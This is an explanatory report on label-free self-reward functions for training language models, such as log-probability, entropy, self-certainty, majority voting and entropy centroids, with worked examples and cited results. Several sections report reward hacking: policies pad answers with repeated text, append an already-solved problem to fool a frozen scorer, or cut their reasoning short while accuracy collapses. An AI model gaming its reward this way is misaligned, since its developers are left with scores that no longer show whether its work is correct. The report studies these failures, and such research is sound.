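# Self-reward functions other than log-probability in language model self-improvement

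## What a self-reward function is, and the limits of log-probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually score the model's answers and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Most of these scores come from outside the model, either from people who rate the answers or from a program that compares them with known solutions. A self-reward function is a score that developers compute from the model alone, without labels, tests or a separately trained judge.

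Self-reward functions are attractive mostly because they reduce the need for human labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these labels cost money and become hard to get once models match the experts who would write them. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training. The base model, π_base, is the model before any self-improvement.

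The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the total.

A score is not a self-reward if it comes from comparing an answer with a reference solution, running code against tests, or using a reward model, which is a second network that developers train on human preferences. The boundary is not always clear. He et al. divide label-free rewards into intrinsic and external ones, and they count a method in which the model judges its own solution as external, reasoning that checking is easier than solving. This report counts it as a self-reward because the verdict still comes from the model.

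### Sharpening

Training a model on its own answers adds no new facts, and by the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing existing information cannot create more. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) accepts this and argues that the benefit is computational, because the model already contains better answers than it usually produces and training reduces the computation needed to reach them.

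A language model's most probable answer can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins its answer with "First" with probability 0.6 and with "Each" with probability 0.4. After "First", it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each of those complete answers has probability 0.06. After "Each", one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with "First" and ends with an answer one-sixth as probable as the best one. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model, but finding the most probable answer means searching a space that grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

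Sharpening is any process that tilts the base model towards answers with a higher self-reward. A perfectly sharpened model would return, for every prompt x, the answer y that maximizes r_self(y|x; π_base). For log-probability, partial sharpening is also defined. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it places at least 1 − δ of its probability on the top-scoring answers, for all but a fraction ε of prompts. In practice, just over half is enough, because greedy decoding is certain to find a single best answer that holds more than half the probability.

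This definition does not require the score to track truth. A model can be sharpened towards a useless score, and the paper's theorems would still hold. Whether accuracy improves is an empirical question that depends on whether the answers the model scores highest also tend to be correct. The paper calls the cases where they do "the sharpening mechanism", and cites earlier successes of self-training and its own experiments as evidence for it.

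A self-reward function can be any score derived from the base model. Huang and colleagues mention length-adjusted likelihood, measures of confidence and prompts that turn the model into a judge. They chose plain log-probability for the theory because it is the easiest to analyse. Later papers sometimes describe the idea more narrowly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), for example, summarizes it as sharpening towards high-likelihood responses.

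### Six answers to one question

An invented example helps distinguish the scores. The prompt is "Pens cost 4 dollars for 3. What do 18 pens cost?" and the right answer is 24 dollars. Suppose the model produces the following six samples.

| Sample | Final answer | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 60 | −18 | −0.30 |
| B | 24 | 90 | −36 | −0.40 |
| C | 72 | 10 | −6 | −0.60 |
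| D | 72 | 40 | −20 | −0.50 |
| E | 24 | 120 | −30 | −0.25 |
| F | 54 | 30 | −15 | −0.50 |

The answer 72 comes from multiplying 18 by 4, as if each pen cost 4 dollars, and 54 comes from multiplying 18 by 3. C gives its wrong answer in ten tokens and has the highest log-probability of the six. E, which works through the problem at length, has the second lowest. Dividing by the number of tokens puts E first and C last, and ranks all three correct samples above all three wrong ones.

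A log-probability of −6 means that an exact string of tokens turns up about once in 400 samples, and −30 means about once in ten trillion. Half of the samples can reach 24 even though none of them is very probable, because a correct calculation can be written out in many ways and the probability of the answer 24 is divided among them. A short wrong answer has few variants, so each can hold a larger share of that answer's probability. Log-probability therefore measures the probability of one wording, not of the answer it reaches.

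### From a score to a better model

A score can be used while the model answers, during training, or both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) treats these uses as one paradigm with many reward sources. This grouping makes sense because the training methods below work the same way wherever the score comes from.

Best-of-N samples N answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no training. If the base model produces a top-scoring answer with probability p, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, it takes about 60 samples to have a 95% chance of getting one. In the pen example, best-of-6 by log-probability returns C.

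Generating N samples for every question takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues therefore also run best-of-N once over a collection of prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers as probable as possible. The model then produces in one attempt an answer similar to the one it would have selected from N. A model fine-tuned this way on the pen question would learn to imitate C, including its brevity.

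Selecting a winner uses only the ranking. Reinforcement learning can also use the size of the score, and the usual objective contains a brake:

maximize E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over those same answers, which is zero when the policy has not moved and grows as it drifts away. The number β sets the price of drifting. The objective has an exact solution:

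π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Absorbing the reward into the logarithm turns the objective for a prompt into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_new). The policy π affects only the second term, which reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_new, so π_new is the optimum.

The new policy is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β). When the reward is log π_base, the new policy is proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, training squares every probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable answer.

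The formula also shows that ranking two strings correctly may not be enough to make the better one more probable. E's per-token average is 0.35 higher than C's, but C's initial log-probability is 24 higher than E's. E becomes more probable than C only if 0.35/β exceeds 24, which requires β below about 0.015.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same solution differently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced it as a way to train on human preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method solves the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels Z(x), leaving a difference that depends only on the policy and the base model. Training increases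 this difference in favor of the preferred answer. With a self-reward, the preferred answer is the one that scores higher. Log-probability would score C above B, so the policy would learn from a pair ranked in the wrong order.

Ordinary DPO records only which of two answers won. Huang and colleagues analyse a variant that also trains the policy to match the size of the score gap, by minimizing the squared difference between the policy's implied gap and the actual one. This variant is weak on near-ties because the policy must fit the scores very precisely to separate the best answer from a close runner-up, whereas best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead.

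Policy-gradient methods train on fresh rollouts instead of a fixed set of pairs. Many self-reward experiments use one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy answers each prompt several times. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages.

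With log-probability as the reward, the advantages for the pen samples are +1.51 for C, −0.93 for E and −1.55 for B, so training would suppress two correct solutions and promote a wrong one. With the per-token average, they are +1.44 for E and −1.44 for C. The two sets of rewards differ in scale by a factor of almost a hundred, but the advantages are similar in size because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with correctness rewards, this division also gives larger advantages to prompts with little variation among the answers. With a self-reward, trivial differences in score can presumably affect an update as much as meaningful ones.

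### What log-probability achieved

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on seven models, including four of Microsoft's small Phi models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six tasks were GSM8k (elementary school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), ProntoQA (true-or-false logical reasoning) and three college science subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU. For each question, they sampled up to 50 answers and kept the one with the highest log-probability under the base model.

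This beat ordinary sampling for every pair of model and task. The result against greedy decoding, the tougher and more relevant baseline, was much weaker. Each model improved on at least one task, and on each task at least one model improved. Most of the gain came by N = 10 or 20. In the several pairs where log-probabilities were compared, correct answers tended to have higher values than incorrect ones, which is direct evidence for the assumption behind the scheme, at least for these models.

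Fine-tuning on the selected answers kept part of the benefit. The figures are lifts in accuracy relative to greedy decoding by the original model.

| Model and task | Lift in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.24 ± 2.41 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.46 ± 1.08 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.88 ± 5.55 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, GSM8k | 1.82 ± 0.64 |

These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works. The four pairs were chosen because best-of-N had looked promising on them, and the results come from the best checkpoint of each run after a search over training settings. Mistral-7B took roughly 90% of its training steps to recover from an initial drop. On GSM8k the accuracy curve was noisy, and log-probability tracked accuracy less well than on the other datasets. Even so, selection alone is unlikely to explain a 19% gain from a score that involves no outside judgement.

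In some cases accuracy fell as N grew, though with a good score, more candidates should give a better winner. The paper gives two causes, a weak base model and answer length. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct did so poorly on some tasks that its log-probabilities carried little information about correctness, and increasing N only found more confident errors. Short answers also have higher log-probability, so a larger N gives more chances to find a very short one, and an answer that skips the reasoning steps is more often wrong. This length problem occurred with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8k, and it also occurs with sample C.

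Two other scores generally gave larger gains than plain log-probability in the same experiments. One was length-normalized log-probability, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The other was majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer.

For nearly all models and tasks, at least one of the 50 samples was almost always correct, so a perfect selector would have scored close to 100%. This is partly luck, since four of the six tasks offer only a handful of options and 50 attempts will hit the right one by chance. He and colleagues criticise this kind of measure on multiple-choice questions for the same reason. Luck explains much less on GSM8k and MATH, where the answers are numbers. On those tasks, the models were producing correct solutions, but selecting by log-probability failed to pick them out.

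### Length normalization under training pressure

Dividing by length appears to fix the score completely in the table of pen answers, and it may come close when the score is only used to choose among samples from an unchanged model. A score is more likely to fail when it is used for training, because the policy can move towards answers that the base model would almost never produce.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using a separate run for each of several self-rewards. When the reward was the raw probability of the answer, which ranks answers exactly as log-probability does, the responses kept getting shorter while the model grew more confident. They suggest that averaging over tokens would probably ease this. But another of their rewards, which they call trajectory-level entropy, was already the average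 log-probability per token, and it also failed because the model padded its answers with repeated text.

Sample D, which wrongly answers 72, has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.50. Once a model begins to repeat itself, the next repetition is highly predictable, so suppose D gains sixty repeated tokens at −0.02 each. Its total is now −21.2 over 100 tokens, an average of about −0.21, and it ranks above E even though its reasoning hasn't changed. Each added token lowers the total log-probability, and any token more predictable than the average of those before it raises the average, but neither score measures whether the answer is right.

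### Frozen and moving scorers

In all of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the frozen base model did the scoring, even after the policy had changed. In much of the later work, the policy being trained also computes the rewards, so the scorer changes with every update.

Whether the scorer is frozen or moving changes the training objective. With a frozen scorer and no regularization, the policy maximizes the average of log π_base(y|x), so its best strategy is to return the answer the base model considered most probable. With a moving scorer, it maximizes the average of log π(y|x), which is the negative of its own entropy. Any policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt achieves this maximum, whatever the answer is. Huang and colleagues note that such training can still sharpen the base model, at least heuristically, if the policy starts from the base model. The starting point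 keeps the policy on sensible answers, since the objective no longer does.

A moving scorer also makes the sharpening compound over rounds. Take log-probability as the reward, set β = 1, and suppose that each round reaches the exact optimum, which then serves as the reference for the next. After one, two and three rounds, the policy is proportional to π_base to the power 2, 3 and 4 if the scorer is frozen, and 2, 4 and 8 if it moves with the policy. Real training takes small, noisy steps and never reaches these optima, but He and colleagues describe the same feedback, in which an update makes the favoured answer more probable, the higher probability keeps its reward the highest or raises it, and the next update pushes in the same direction.

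Freezing the reward doesn't guarantee safety either. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards by majority vote on those first samples, and ran 1,024 updates without refreshing them. The reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Running so many updates on stale samples would cause problems for most training methods, and probably contributed as much to the result as the reward did. Still, the test shows that a policy can maximize a fixed self-reward while losing its mathematical ability.

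The ways log-probability fails are predictable from its formula, and every other signal can be analysed in the same way. The first question is what the developer computes, from which tokens or samples, and whether the scorer stays fixed or changes. The second is how well the model must be able to evaluate its own answers for a high score to mean a correct one. The third is what besides correctness could raise the score. This last question tends to matter most under training, because the policy will drift towards whatever raises the score most easily.

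## Rewards for concentrated next-token predictions

Log-probability uses only the probability of the sampled token at each position. Several other self-reward functions use the model's whole distribution over the vocabulary. They score an answer highly if the model's predictions, on average, put most of their probability on a few tokens. The reasoning is that a model spreads its probability widely when it is uncertain how to continue.

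### Entropy, self-certainty and the top-two margin

Write p_t for the distribution at position t, T for the number of tokens in the answer and |V| for the size of the vocabulary. The entropy of p_t is H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v). It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log |V|, when all tokens are equally likely. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward an answer with its negative average entropy, a method they call RENT:

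r(x, y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

Self-certainty compares the prediction with the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the probability 1/|V|. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use it as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. The score at one position is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the score of an answer is the average over its positions:

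KL(U ‖ p) = −log |V| − (1/|V|) Σ_v log p(v)

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this expansion with both signs reversed, which would make the score fall as predictions become more concentrated. The self-certainty values in the paper's experiments are positive and rise during training, so the error is probably only in the text.

The simplest of the three scores is the margin, the gap between the two largest next-token probabilities at each position. Niekerk and colleagues proposed RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback), which uses the margin, in 2025. Jin and colleagues average the margin over all positions.

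Negative entropy is also a divergence from the uniform distribution, apart from a constant, because KL(p ‖ U) = log |V| − H(p). Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty instead weights all tokens equally, so most of the weight goes to tokens that would make no sense at a given position.

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to make the scores disagree.

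| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| q = (0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.62 | 2.46 | 0.40 |

The top token has probability 0.7 in both rows. Entropy and self-certainty rank q as more confident than p, because q practically rules out two tokens, while the margin ranks it as less confident, because it has a strong runner-up. Neither ranking is right in general. If the runner-up in q starts a competing answer, the model is uncertain about the answer, but if it is just a synonym of the top token, the model is uncertain only about the wording.

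Self-certainty depends mostly on unlikely tokens. If the two smallest probabilities in q drop from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the second-largest probability rises to compensate, entropy changes by 0.006 while self-certainty rises by 0.35. The effect is much stronger with real vocabularies. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty started at 23.8, which means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was below one in twenty billion. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, whereas entropy can't fall below zero and the margin can't exceed one. A policy whose predictions are already almost deterministic can therefore still raise its self-certainty by making negligible probabilities smaller.

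Zhao and colleagues still had reasons to choose self-certainty. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that it was less biased towards long answers than entropy or perplexity, and that best-of-N selection by self-certainty kept improving as N grew, unlike selection by other confidence measures.

Entropy, self-certainty and margin do not depend on which token the sampler drew. Suppose that, after some calculation about the pens, the model gives "24" a probability of 0.7 and "72" a probability of 0.3. Each of the three scores is the same at that position for both tokens, whereas the log-probability is −0.36 for "24" and −1.20 for "72". The three scores therefore reward an answer for reaching positions where the next token is predictable. They can favor one number over the other only through the tokens that follow it.

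The training method also matters. GRPO uses the score only to weight finished answers. A developer could instead differentiate the score itself, which would directly concentrate every prediction, whether right or wrong. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with self-certainty, it led to reward hacking and a collapse in performance, while the GRPO version trained reliably in their experiments.

### Log-probability in other forms

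Some rewards that seem to belong to this family are actually log-probability. Agarwal and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduced EM-RL, which has a sequence-level and a token-level version. Yang, Fu and colleagues' survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the sequence-level reward as log π(y|x), the log-probability of the whole answer. The name "entropy" still fits because, when the scorer is updated along with the policy, this reward trains the policy to minimize its own entropy. Jin and colleagues divide the sequence-level reward by the answer's length, which gives the trajectory-level entropy that He and colleagues also tested.

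EM-RL's token-level version sums −H(p_t) over the answer without dividing by T. At each position, it replaces the drawn token's log-probability, used in the sequence-level version, with the expected value. By the chain rule for entropy, the two versions therefore have the same average over the policy's answers. They can still rank individual answers differently, and GRPO uses the rewards of individual answers. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses intrinsic rewards theoretically and, as Jin and colleagues describe it, tests how far they scale on mathematics.

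RLSC, from *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li and colleagues, 2025), rewards the probability π(y|x) without the logarithm. This preserves the ranking of answers but greatly changes the gaps between their rewards. Among the six pen samples, C has a probability of about 0.0025 and the next most probable, F, about 0.0000003. GRPO would give C an advantage of +2.24 and each of the other five about −0.45, so the three correct solutions would be penalised about as much as the two other wrong ones. With the logarithm, C's advantage was +1.51. Removing it strengthens the push towards the most probable string, which in this case is wrong.

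### What the model has to get right

These rewards can help only if token-level confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The confidence values don't have to be accurate. A model that is 99% confident in its correct answers and 98% confident in its wrong ones is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong, but its confidence still ranks them perfectly. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is calibrated overall, but its confidence can't be used to rank its answers.

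GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a confidence reward helps in training only if the model tends to be more confident in the correct answers to a given question than in the incorrect ones. A model that is confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones can show a strong overall correlation between confidence and correctness without meeting this requirement.

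Yang and colleagues add the condition, from the work on EM-RL, that the base model must already give useful probability to good solutions, as sharpening in general requires.

Confidence may also predict correctness better in some parts of an answer than in others. Prabhudesai and colleagues computed confidence from different parts of the response and measured how closely each correlated with accuracy. The correlation was strongest for the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and weak for the early ones. RENT nonetheless averages over the whole response, so on a long solution most of its reward comes from tokens where confidence is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

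### Gains on mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, and updated the scorer along with the policy. As a baseline, they ran GRPO with ground-truth rewards and the same settings. The table gives the 3B model's accuracy in percent, including on two tests of coding, which the training data did not cover. LiveCodeBench asks for programs that solve competition problems, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of a given program.

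| Benchmark | Base model | Self-certainty | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

On mathematics, training with the unlabelled reward produced most of the improvement that training with correct answers did, and on code it produced more. The trained models often wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language before giving the program or the required output, which may explain the gain on code.

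The 1.5B model improved far more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. The base model could barely follow the chat format and produced repetitive nonsense, so much of what it learned was how to give a readable answer.

After only ten updates, the 3B model trained on self-certainty scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, ahead of ground-truth training at the same point. Both scores are slightly higher than its final ones in the table, so self-certainty's whole benefit on mathematics came within those ten updates. Training on ground truth continued to improve the model after that.

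Prabhudesai and colleagues used RENT to train six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, separately on each of five benchmarks. Except on GSM8K, they trained on the same questions they later used for testing, without the answers. This is a legitimate way to adapt a model to a particular test, but it gives little evidence of how the model would perform on new questions.

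They also ran a control in which the reward depended only on whether the answer was in the required format. RENT beat it in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, where most of the models already scored well. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they added runs with random rewards and with Intuitor's self-certainty. In the table, AMC and AIME are American high-school competitions, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

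| Benchmark | Before training | Random reward | Format reward | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| AIME | 11.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| GPQA | 31.1 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 36.5 |

The random and format rewards produced nearly the same results, which suggests that some of the improvement is unrelated to confidence. Averaged over the five benchmarks, random rewards added 2.6 points and entropy added 7.5, so a reward with no information can produce about a third of RENT's gain. The rest of the gain looks real, but its size depends heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems here, so the seven-point lead over self-certainty there amounts to about two problems.

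Zhao and colleagues ranked the methods in the opposite order. In their comparison, self-certainty gave steady improvement, while entropy minimization and random rewards led to collapse. Each group found its own reward better under its own settings, and neither result shows which of the two is better in general.

EM-RL reportedly improves performance in both mathematics and code. In Yang and colleagues' interpretation, the training brings out abilities that the base model already had. They warn that low entropy does not guarantee correct reasoning. The outcome also depends on how uncertain the base model was initially. Continued training can make the model overconfident and worsen its reasoning, and the model may start to omit the transition words between reasoning steps.

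### A frozen scorer that the policy exploited

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared a scorer that was updated during training with a frozen copy of the base model. With the frozen scorer, at around update 100, the policy began appending an already-solved problem to its answers. This text was easy to predict and raised the average self-certainty, so answers became much longer while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen with the updated scorer, and they conclude that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking.

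One comparison is not enough to support that conclusion. A moving scorer closes this loophole if its certainty about appended problems stops being unusually high, but it still rewards any change that makes predictions more concentrated. Later experiments on code used moving scorers throughout, and most still went wrong.

### What happened on code

Jin and colleagues, who include two of Intuitor's developers, ran the most detailed study of these rewards outside mathematics. They mainly trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. They used GRPO on 6,753 competitive programming problems, sampling 16 answers per problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. Four runs used confidence rewards, and a fifth used a ground-truth reward from running the programs against tests. The table shows accuracy on 279 LiveCodeBench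 problems.

| Reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Later accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6 (step 30) | 13.9 (step 160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (step 50) | 9.3 (step 200) |
| Log-probability per token | 15.1 (step 50) | 13.9 (step 170) |
| Top-two margin | 15.0 (step 40) | 13.3 (step 150) |

The ground-truth run reached 15.4% at step 100. One percentage point is about three problems, so token entropy's early lead means little, but all four confidence rewards peaked by step 50 and then declined.

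The answers changed much more than the accuracy. Their average length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while the ground-truth run stayed at about 5,300. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent, and repetition rose from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0%. The policy had learned to produce short answers with little deliberation, which contain few uncertain tokens.

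This shortening may also explain part of the early improvement. With an average length of 7,300 tokens and a limit of 8,192, many answers must have been cut off before the program was complete. A reward that favours brevity would let more of them finish, which would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning, although the policy eventually cuts the reasoning too.

An appendix describes runs that failed in the opposite direction. With 16 samples per problem, runs that used token entropy, per-token log-probability or the margin as the reward ended with answers of 8,000 tokens or more and almost no entropy. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the short answers at step 100, but the answers may have shrunk first and grown to the length limit later. Both outcomes are possible because adding padding and cutting uncertain tokens each raise a per-token average.

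To test the ranking assumption, Jin and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem from the models at step 105 and compared the confidence of correct and incorrect ones. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random correct program has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. On all four measures of confidence, the correlation was weaker after self-certainty training than after ground-truth training. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the two groups' confidence values overlapped more than before. Training on the other three rewards had the same effect.

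Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH500, where the model trained on self-certainty separated its correct and incorrect answers better than the one trained on ground truth. The studies differ in subject, base model and length of training, any of which could explain the disagreement. Both tests also appear to pool answers to different questions, so some of the separation may only reflect which questions were easy. The code result is more worrying because it suggests that training on confidence weakens the link between confidence and correctness, which was the reason for rewarding confidence.

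### Attempts to delay the collapse

Jin and colleagues varied the settings to see whether the decline was avoidable. Sampling 8 answers per problem instead of 16 slowed the decline when self-certainty was the reward, and accuracy was still 14.6% after 80 steps. Higher sampling temperatures, which make the sampler choose unlikely tokens more often, generally lowered final accuracy. A small KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy and helped somewhat with most of the rewards, but the answers still shrank to about 1,000–1,500 tokens.

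The two rewards differed most clearly when training updated the model three times on each batch of answers instead of once. Accuracy rose to 17.7% with the ground-truth reward, which measures correctness, but fell to 8.3% with token entropy, which measures confidence. The ground-truth run also used a looser limit on the size of each update.

A short period of confidence training may still be useful preparation for training on test results. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from the self-certainty run and trained them for 40 more steps on test results. Starting from step 50 gave 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from ground-truth training from scratch, while starting from step 105 gave 12.0%. A developer could in principle save some of the work of writing tests this way, but would have to know when to stop the confidence training. Longer confidence training did not always do lasting damage. After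 token-entropy training, the late checkpoint recovered to 14.8%, compared with 15.1% for the early one.

Results for other models are mixed. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, answers also became shorter, and ground-truth training was clearly better. In a version of the 1.5B experiment with a 16,000-token limit, random rewards reached 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, ahead of the best confidence reward at 14.5%. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which reached 41.5% with self-certainty and 34.6% with ground truth, an advantage that lasted until training ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two were nearly equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

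Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can benefit from confidence rewards without the severe collapse seen in smaller ones. But the 7B model collapsed, so size alone can't explain the difference. They also didn't train Qwen3-4B with random rewards, which would have helped show how much of its gain came from self-certainty. The Qwen3-4B result is a good reason to doubt their statement that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't yet show which models would avoid it.

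### Where the uncertainty falls

*Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by the position of its uncertain passages. Averaging uncertainty over the whole answer ignores position. That seems wrong, because a model may need to consider several approaches before it settles on one, whereas uncertainty in the last lines suggests that something is unresolved.

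An uncertain passage, or high-entropy phase, starts at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% and ends once two consecutive tokens fall in the bottom 80%. The entropy centroid is the average position of these passages, weighted by their lengths, divided by the length of the answer. Suppose a 100-token answer has uncertain passages at tokens 11–30 and 71–80. Their midpoints are 20.5 and 75.5 and their lengths are 20 and 10, so the centroid is (20 × 20.5 + 10 × 75.5) / (30 × 100), or about 0.39. If the short passage were at tokens 11–20 and the long one at 71–90, the centroid would be about 0.59, with the same number of uncertain tokens.

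Among 64 answers to one question, the median centroid was about 0.47 for correct answers and 0.55 for incorrect ones. The selection method samples 64 answers (32 for code), discards outliers and keeps the answer with the lowest centroid. On the 2025 AIME, the method raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 76.5% for a single sample to 90.0%, while selecting by self-certainty lowered it to 70.0%. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools, the method improved all five models in the main comparison, while selecting by self-certainty made four of them worse.

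With Qwen3-14B, however, self-certainty selected better answers than the centroid on logic puzzles (50.3% against 45.4%) and slightly better ones on LiveCodeBench. The AIME results also come from 30 problems, so the comparison supports the general idea more strongly than it supports any particular margin.

The experiments used the centroid only to select answers from an unchanged model. As a training reward, it would encourage padding as much as an average does. Adding 100 predictable tokens to the end of the example answer would lower its centroid from 0.39 to 0.19 without improving the solution.

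In *ETS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a broader set of signals: token confidence, entropy, self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer. They needed a reward that doesn't use ground truth for a method that samples from the optimum of the KL-regularized objective without training. Agreement gave the distribution of rewards closest to that of the ground truth. It has an advantage in form because, like the ground-truth reward, it gives each answer either 0 or 1, but it is also the only one of the four signals that compares the final answers themselves.

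## Rewards for agreement among sampled answers

There are too many solutions ending in 24 to add up their probabilities one by one, but sampling gives an estimate of the total. If half the samples end in 24, the total is about one half. Rewards for agreement use this estimate by scoring a solution on how many other samples reach the same answer, whatever their wording.

The most common version is majority voting. For each prompt, the policy produces several answers, and a program extracts the final result from each. The most frequent result becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as the correct answer. Samples that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

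Among the six pen samples, the most common answer is 24, which appears three times, while 72 appears twice and 54 once. Samples A, B and E therefore get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean and the standard deviation of the six rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives A, B and E an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Sample C gets 0 even though it is short and log-probability ranked it first. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning either, so a solution that reached 24 through two errors that cancel out would get the same reward as a sound one.

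*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced a softer version, EMPO (entropy-minimized policy optimization). EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. It aims to lower semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens.

| Final answer | Samples | Voting reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
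| 24 | A, B, E | 1 | +1.00 | 3/6 | +0.89 |
| 72 | C, D | 0 | −1.00 | 2/6 | −0.45 |
| 54 | F | 0 | −1.00 | 1/6 | −1.79 |

EMPO penalises a runner-up less than an isolated answer, which helps when the correct answer narrowly loses. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding this information about the distribution of answers. EMPO and majority voting still both push the model towards a single answer. EMPO's average reward is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which reaches its maximum of 1 only if every sample gives the same answer. The EMPO paper warns that a model could exploit this by becoming confident in a frequent wrong answer without careful reasoning.

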